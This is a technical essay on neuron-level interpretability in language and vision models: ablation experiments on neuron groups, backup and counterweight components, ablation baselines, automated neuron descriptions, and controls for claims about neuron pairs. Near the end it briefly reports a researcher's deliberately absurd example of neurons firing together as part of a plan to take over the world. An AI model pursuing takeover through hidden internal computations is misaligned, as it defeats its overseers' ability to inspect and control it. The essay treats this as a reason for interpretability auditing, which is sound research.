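One group of neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. Without the group, the most probable word is "crucial", at 0.33.

The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To test whether the model generally needs the group after "an", Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. Ablating these six gave a median KL of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they kept these six plus four always-on neurons and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median KL was only 0.053. For a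 small share of prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an example", the predictions hardly depended on the group.

The researchers next took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons. Every other MLP neuron in the six layers stayed at zero, apart from the always-on ones:

| Group members kept | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
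| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

In the table, the KL is 0.06 with all six neurons present. Removing either the layer-5 or the layer-14 neuron adds at most about 0.01, but removing both adds 0.59, so their interaction is between 0.57 and 0.59. Removing the neurons separately therefore misses almost all of their joint effect. Although the layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself, removing it alone from the group barely changes the KL.

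Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. Redundant voting doesn't require any neuron to respond to another's absence. Suppose each neuron adds 2 to the logit of vowel-initial words, relative to all other words, and the total lead is 6. Vowel-initial words then have a probability of 0.998. Removing one neuron lowers it to 0.982 (KL 0.011), and removing two lowers it to 0.881 (KL 0.115). The interaction in KL is +0.093, even though the effects on the logits add exactly. Repeating the experiment with logits as the measure would show how much of the real interaction comes from the probability saturating near 1.

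### When one neuron dominates

Another group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe", the model repeats "Delta", but without the group it predicts "location". In the same kind of experiment, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. This shows that the neuron is critical, but not how much the other six contribute. A group can pass all three tests even if some of its members do nothing, so the tests on subsets matter.

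The smallest example is a pair of neurons in layer 29 that suppress the word "fraction" and its variants. After "we could conceivably give", the intact model assigns "fractions" a probability of 0.21, and removing the pair raises it to 0.74. The paper gives no figures for removing one neuron at a time, so how their effects combine is unknown.

The missing experiment is to remove each neuron separately. Removing both raises the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74, an increase of about 2.4 in the logit. If the neurons contribute equally and their effects on the logit add, removing either one should raise the probability to about 0.46. If either neuron can produce the full effect without the other, the probability should stay near 0.21. If removing one neuron raises it to 0.74 and removing the other does nothing, the first neuron accounts for the whole effect and the second doesn't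 belong in the group.

### How much the groups cover

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, and groups of at most 16 neurons did so on 6.7%. With the 128-neuron limit, coverage fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single group to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve layers.

The 10.3% figure overstates the evidence for joint action, since a group may have only one neuron in the layer where it passes the test. The four-layer figure is better evidence because it must involve at least four neurons, though some of them may contribute nothing.

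With thousands of groups and many subsets of layers to try, some groups will also pass by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers took groups from a smaller run with one million prompts and swapped neurons between them within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers. The real groups covered 9.94% of prompts, about 3.4 times as many as the shuffled groups, which covered 2.91%. Shuffled groups probably pass mostly when they include one neuron that is strong enough by itself.

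The same comparison is direct evidence that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation and ignored their effect on the prediction, coverage was only 2.5% to 2.7%. This was slightly below the coverage of the shuffled groups, which still consisted of neurons that the full score had selected.

A language model classified the function of each group found at one resolution setting. It labeled 42% as completing common phrases and about 20% as suppressing particular tokens. Only 3% of the groups were grammatical, but they accounted for 15% of the explained prompts because a few of them apply very widely.

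The method scores and ablates neurons only at the last token, so it misses groups that work across several positions. It also allows each neuron to belong to only one group at each resolution setting, although the weekday features and the 28 arithmetic neurons suggest that groups often share neurons. In the "an" case, sufficiency means only that six neurons plus four always-on ones are enough in six layers, while the attention heads and the other 26 layers work normally.

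The score can also miss perfect backups. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) as an OR gate. When x and y are both 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both would score zero. A search that removes components one at a time instead discards whichever input it tries first and keeps the other. For all these reasons, the prompts without a matching group may still depend on small groups of neurons.

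### Compensation by other components

When researchers remove one component, others can make up for part of the loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the gap between the logits of the correct and wrong names changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight other heads, known as backup name movers, compensated for much of the loss. Removing the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so testing the heads one at a time would have greatly underestimated their combined effect.

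Gong and colleagues find backups by comparing a head's effect before and after they remove the primary heads. If there are two primary heads, s and t, the harm from removing head u changes by

I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

where the last term is a three-way interaction that no pair reveals. One comparison therefore captures every interaction between u and the removed heads. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. After they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the result doesn't simply reflect general disruption.

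However, not all eight "backup" heads behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Their results may differ from those of Gong and colleagues partly because they substituted outputs from another prompt, while Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero.

Some compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides its running state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a component usually makes the state smaller, which increases the remaining components' effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the removed head supplied 0.5 directly. If the scaling strengthens the rest by 2%, the logit falls by only 0.31. If it strengthens the rest by 6%, the logit rises slightly. Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed such rises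 after zero ablation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, and they estimate that this scaling possibly accounts for 30% of compensation. They also found that compensation varied so much from token to token that a single explanation seemed unlikely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied true-or-false questions in four language models and adjusted the signal in one or two core neurons by degrees instead of simply deleting it. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later neuron or direction was close to a straight line,

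E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switched on after a failure would show no change at first and then a sudden jump. They conclude that many apparent backups are counterweights, which always oppose the core but do so less when its signal disappears.

For example, suppose a core neuron contributes 5 and a counterweight subtracts 2, leaving 3. Removing the core lowers the output by only 3, because the counterweight has no effect without it. Removing the counterweight raises the output by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The interaction is 3 − 3 − (−2) = +2, even though neither neuron can replace the other, so a positive interaction doesn't prove there is a backup. The separate effects help distinguish the two cases, because removing a dormant backup does nothing, while removing a counterweight improves the prediction.

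Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for 68 of 81 directions, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had selected directions connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. The fitted lines also predicted the effects at intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. This is good evidence for counterweights on this task, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups on other tasks.

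Opposing neurons might also explain why, in the "an" experiment, removing the six neurons gave a higher median KL (4.99) than removing nearly every neuron in the same layers (3.15). Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, where removing the 26 heads of the name circuit did more harm than removing all 144 heads. Without the circuit, the other heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

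### What to put in a neuron's place

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, which is not a neutral value for many neurons. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2.1 when a feature is present and 1.9 when it is absent. The feature changes the activation by 0.2, but zero ablation changes it by about ten times as much. Later layers then receive a value that never normally occurs, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the feature.

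Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, which here would be about 2. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input, so the value is always one that occurs naturally. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

The choice of ablation could matter for the "fraction" pair. If the two neurons suppress the word by the same amount everywhere, they apply a fixed correction and don't respond to the text. Zero ablation would then remove the suppression and make the pair look important, while mean ablation would change almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their results don't distinguish a fixed correction from a response to the text.

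The average can be unnatural too, particularly for groups. If two neurons encode months on a circle, their average is the centre, which represents no month. Resampling instead moves them to another month's point, provided both activations come from the same input, since drawing them separately could produce a combination that never occurs. Resampling also needs many repetitions, because each replacement brings information from its own input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that resampling averages the effects of the activations, while mean ablation averages the activations themselves.

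Setting a neuron to its mean activation can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zero ablation did significantly less damage in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that a ReLU neuron often outputs zero but rarely outputs its mean. Researchers can also set a neuron to its most common activation or, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), to a constant chosen to harm the model's performance least.

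A practical check is to repeat the measurement with a different replacement for the removed activations. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) did this for groups of heads in the name circuit. Under mean ablation, the interaction per pair of heads was 6.8 times as large between the name movers and the heads that oppose them as between the name movers and the backup heads. Under zero ablation, it was 5.3 times as large. The interactions changed in size, but their ranking was the same in every version of the prompts.

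## What joint explanations add to single-neuron explanations

Ablating a group of neurons can show that the group matters, but not what each neuron responds to or how their contributions combine. Researchers usually study the neurons separately and write a short description of each, such as "adverbs ending in -ly". A joint explanation is worth the extra work if it predicts something that a list of these descriptions doesn't.

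### Describing and scoring one neuron

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many to describe by hand, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the task in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was very active, with its activation at each token, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description scored 1 and a useless one about 0. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons.

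Later systems try more candidate descriptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions from a project in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron. A second model, trained for the purpose, predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the project kept the one that predicted them best. That candidate may have scored highest partly by chance, so it needs to be scored again on text that wasn't used to choose it.

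Strong activations dominate a correlation, so even a properly computed score can overrate a description. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on two of 100 tokens, 2 on another 20 and 0 on the rest. A description that covers only the two strongest tokens gives predictions of 10 for those and 0 for all others. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.86, although the description misses 20 of the 22 tokens on which the neuron is active and two thirds of its total activation.

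Shilov and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who documented observational and causal errors in generated descriptions of neurons. In an observational error, the neuron doesn't fire where the description implies it should, or fires elsewhere. In a causal error, changing the neuron doesn't have the effect the description implies.

### What a list of descriptions leaves out

Even perfect descriptions of two neurons don't determine what the pair encodes. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on text about sport and 0 on other text, while neuron B has an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on other text. A later neuron could combine them in several ways:

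| The later neuron fires when | What it detects | Response to French sports text after removing B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B > 1.5 | Sports text in French | Stops firing |
| A + B > 0.5 | Sports text or French text | Still fires |
| A − B > 0.5 | Sports text in other languages | Starts firing by mistake |

The descriptions of A and B are the same in every row. They don't include the weight on each neuron, whether the two must fire together, or whether one can replace the other.

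Adding the later weights and thresholds to the list would settle this example. But a list of good, imperfect descriptions can still explain the joint code poorly, especially if the network subtracts one neuron from another. Suppose two neurons vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6, and each description's predictions correlate at 0.8 with its neuron's actual activations. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the predictions, the predicted sum correlates at 0.88 with the actual sum, but the predicted difference correlates at only 0.32 with the actual difference. Subtraction removes most of what the neurons share, which is the part the descriptions predict best, and keeps both sets of errors.

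A list of neurons with accurate descriptions and weights is sufficient if the neurons' effects add, because one can then predict the effect of removing both neurons from the effects of removing each. The list is also nearly sufficient if one neuron produces almost all of the effect, like the layer-23 neuron in the name-copying group. But removing any one of the six neurons that promote vowels after "an" does almost nothing, so a list of six separate effects would badly underestimate the group's effect.

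A joint description may be useful even when the neurons' effects add. Three long descriptions of everything that activates the "social security" neurons, one for each neuron, would all include that phrase, but a reader would have to notice that it is the only phrase they share.

### The case for joint units

Doubts about single neurons are older than the recent work on language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* traces them to Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random weighted sums of neurons. That result undermines the idea that neurons are special, but it doesn't show that any other set of directions is better. The result also conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that individual neurons in language models predicted word pairs better than random axes did.

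*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of most variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons on two measures of completeness, and more interpretable explanations in a user study.

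Components can be more complete than single neurons, as the earlier pair with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6 shows. The pair's first principal component is the unweighted sum of the two neurons, which accounts for 80% of their total variation. Knowing one neuron accounts for all of its own variation but only 36% of the other's, or 68% of the total. The component therefore summarises the activations better, but it doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning.

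Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested meaning more directly in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, with 481 participants in three online experiments. In two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, they compared neurons with directions from dictionary learning. This family of methods, which includes sparse autoencoders, re-expresses a whole layer's activations in terms of learned directions. They counted a set of units as more interpretable if people could reliably recognise a common visual pattern in the images that activated a unit most, and then identify that pattern in new images. Participants did better with the dictionary directions, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

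Colin and colleagues also found that the choice of units affects how the two classifiers compare. The network with rotated features in the first section shows how this might happen. It would seem hard to interpret in a comparison based on neurons, although a dictionary could recover both features perfectly.

The study is good evidence that people find these joint units clearer, but not that pairs specifically are clearer, since a dictionary direction can combine hundreds of neurons. Dictionary learning also chooses its directions to separate patterns in the data, which nobody did when choosing the neurons. The test uses the images that activate a unit most strongly, so a direction could do well even if its moderate activations had no clear meaning or the network made no use of it.

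In the early layers of InceptionV1, for example, researchers had already studied neurons that detect curves at different angles, but some angles seemed to have no detector. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set. The network did represent curves at those angles, but they had no obvious neuron, so someone who inspected one neuron at a time would have concluded that it didn't.

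Joint units can also give better control over a model's output, as in the steering experiments by Shafran and colleagues. These results don't show that single neurons are useless, and recent work on language models suggests that earlier comparisons underrated them.

### Neuron circuits as small as autoencoder circuits

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features by counting how many of each it takes to reproduce Llama-3.1-8B's subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should favour "does" over "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They measured this preference as m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

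For each of four sentence templates, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on m over 300 pairs of sentences. They kept the top k units as the circuit and set the rest to their average activations. They then scored circuits on 40 new pairs per template:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m intact − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m intact − m with nothing)

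"Nothing" means every unit is set to its average. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with nothing, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

In earlier comparisons, circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. The first was to use the MLP activations themselves as the neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had used the 4,096 numbers in an MLP layer's output, which have no privileged basis, and one active neuron can change all of them.

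The other change was a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another and averages the slope of m along the way. Arora and colleagues consider it noisy in deep models. Their method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their behaviour on the current sentence, which makes the slopes more stable. It needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. They used this simplified model only to rank neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

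With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own components, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations, with an error that may affect the output. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neuron activations were also competitive with autoencoder features. But the main benchmark consists of short, artificial sentences with a single grammatical choice, so it is weak evidence about longer reasoning.

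### The Dallas question

Arora and colleagues studied a task with several steps by asking a chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Their method identified 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups.

The descriptions of individual neurons often don't match the role of the group. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group has three, and the description of one is words ending in "un", though "Austin" does not. Someone who read only these descriptions would have trouble guessing what either group does here.

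The researchers tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. The six-neuron group for the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer.

These tests are encouraging, though the researchers selected the neurons by their descriptions, grouped them by hand and picked one multiplier for each group. The results show that the groups can affect the answer in sensible ways, but not that every member contributes or that these 23 neurons explain more than another selection from the 257 would.

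Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of 50 similar questions. A single-neuron explanation covers this effect well, since the neuron's description also concerns state capitals. An explanation of the "Dallas" group, however, has to cover how a Houston neuron and a Texas neuron together help represent Dallas.

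### Whether most neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, including some he helped publicise. thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

One of those examples is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

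Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports a simpler example of a hidden common factor, shared word forms such as "bank".

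In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each side of this range is a pole. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and for many of those neurons the two jobs would differ.

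He also reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Sampling error for this figure is usually within four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. The 1.7% figure from 2023 was for the same model but used different tools and a different standard, so the two figures don't measure improvement on a single scale. thezvi makes the same point about comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen.

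Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His concern is fair, because a broad enough description can unite almost any set of inputs. The V-shape explanation is stronger than a relabelling because we can test it on new images. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is easier to construct after seeing the examples than to use for predicting the next one.

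*Neurons as an interpretable basis* (November 2026), by Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire, analyses small circuits to determine what neurons do. Shilov and colleagues, also at Goodfire, describe it as empirical evidence for sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper's short descriptions can predict and simulate strong activations, which addresses some of the doubt about hand-picked examples. But in the 100-token example above, a description could predict every strong activation and still miss most of the neuron's activity. Moderate activations matter for a pair because two moderate responses may be enough to cross a later neuron's threshold.

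### Clean neurons can still work jointly

Suppose Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. The neuron then has a clear meaning, but it still can't distinguish a cat from a car. The network would need other neurons to do that, such as one for fur and one for metal. The better description changes our account of what the neuron contributes to "cat", but "cat" is still a feature that several neurons encode together.

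Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but even a complete list of what each neuron means on its own would not rule out a dangerous combination. To find one, researchers would have to look at how later layers respond to the two neurons together.

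The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily work separately, either. The OR and AND pairs from the previous section can each be treated as a small circuit. Keeping both neurons preserves the output, and setting both to zero eliminates it, so each circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0. The scores are the same for both pairs, even though the neurons can replace each other only in the OR pair.

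Completeness can at least reveal a missing partner. In the OR circuit, one neuron alone has a faithfulness of 1, so faithfulness doesn't show that the other is missing. Completeness does, because removing only the first neuron leaves the output at 1, which gives a completeness score of 1, the worst value in this example. In the AND circuit, one neuron alone has a faithfulness of 0, so faithfulness is enough to show that something is missing.

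Arora and colleagues tested the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. They started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and estimated how much of each neuron's effect passes through each of its connections to later neurons. Keeping the strongest 10% of the candidate connections gave a faithfulness of more than 80%. A map of connections shows which neurons affect which others, but not always whether two inputs to the same neuron add, cancel or must both be present.

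They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for principled ways to cluster them. Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their groups will turn out to be circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps, while others will repeat the same one or two directions across layers. Both kinds would be sparse, but an explanation of the first would have to show how a neuron's role depends on the step before it, while an explanation of the second would mostly be that several neurons do nearly the same thing.

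### How a joint explanation can mislead

A joint explanation has more freedom than a single-neuron explanation, because the analyst can choose which neurons to combine and how to weight them. Five images can be labelled as containing a feature or not in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A single neuron with one threshold can match 10 of these labellings, if either side of the threshold may indicate the feature. Unless the images' activations line up in some special way, a weighted sum of two neurons can match 22, three neurons can match 30, and four can match all 32.

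If the labels were random, a given pair would therefore fit them perfectly 69% of the time, compared with 31% for a given neuron. A search over thousands of pairs would almost certainly find a perfect fit. Free weights therefore worsen the earlier problem of selecting among pairs.

The weights also determine which images an analyst sees. On a plot of two activations, rotating the direction through a full circle makes each point on the cloud's outer edge the strongest example at some angle. If an analyst tries many angles and stops when the top images look alike, their similarity is poor evidence that the direction has a meaning, because the analyst chose the direction partly for that similarity.

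Even a direction chosen in advance can seem to have a meaning that holds on only one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences in one dataset that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT often seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from a different dataset could suggest another. The same happened with weighted sums of neurons. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

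A neuron that responds to cats and cars, for example, would look like a pure cat detector in a collection of animal photographs. More photographs from the same collection would not correct the mistake, because they would contain no cars either. Joint explanations are especially vulnerable to this error if the second neuron serves to exclude something that the collection lacks. Its activation would then hardly matter, and the analyst might discard the neuron as irrelevant.

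### Checks for a claim about a pair

An analyst should choose the pair, its weights and its description on one set of inputs, then score them on another. Because of the illusion in BERT, the second set should include a different kind of data as well as new examples of the first kind. For a claim about language, the analyst could find the pair using encyclopedia articles and test it on fiction and computer code. The description should also specify what the pair doesn't respond to, so that the new data can prove it wrong.

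Analysts should report the scores for both single neurons next to the pair's score, and should give each neuron the best readout of the kind they allow for the pair. Otherwise the pair may score higher only because its readout has a threshold or a curve that the single-neuron readouts lack. The baseline is the better neuron's score. If that neuron recovers a feature correctly on 90% of new inputs and the pair does so on 92%, the second neuron adds two percentage points, even if it scores only 60% alone.

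Whether a two-point gain is impressive depends on how much an arbitrary partner would add. To measure this, the analyst can keep the first neuron and replace the second with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, one at a time, refitting the weights each time. If 300 of 1,000 random partners do at least as well as the proposed one, the gain is unremarkable. If only two do, the proposed partner probably contributes something specific, provided the analyst didn't find it by searching the layer. After such a search, the fair comparison is with the best partner from an equally large search with shuffled labels.

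Each random partner should be active about as often and as strongly as the neuron it replaces. A neuron that is active on only one input in a thousand can't change the readout on the rest, so almost any active neuron would look special compared with a set of mostly silent partners. Activity also affects how often two neurons fire together. Two independent neurons that are each active on 20% of inputs will both be active on 4% of them, while two that are each active on 1% will both be active on only 0.01%. Shilov and colleagues correct for a similar effect when they build their graph. They don't report matching the six random neurons in their "an" experiment for activity, so that baseline is a weaker control than the shuffled groups.

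The same controls apply to interventions. An analyst who claims that two neurons act jointly should report the effects of changing each one alone, changing both, and making equally large changes to matched pairs. For the sport and French neurons, the most informative test would use French and English text, each with and without sport. If detecting French sports text requires both neurons, removing either should impair the network's response to that text while leaving its responses to the other three combinations mostly unchanged.
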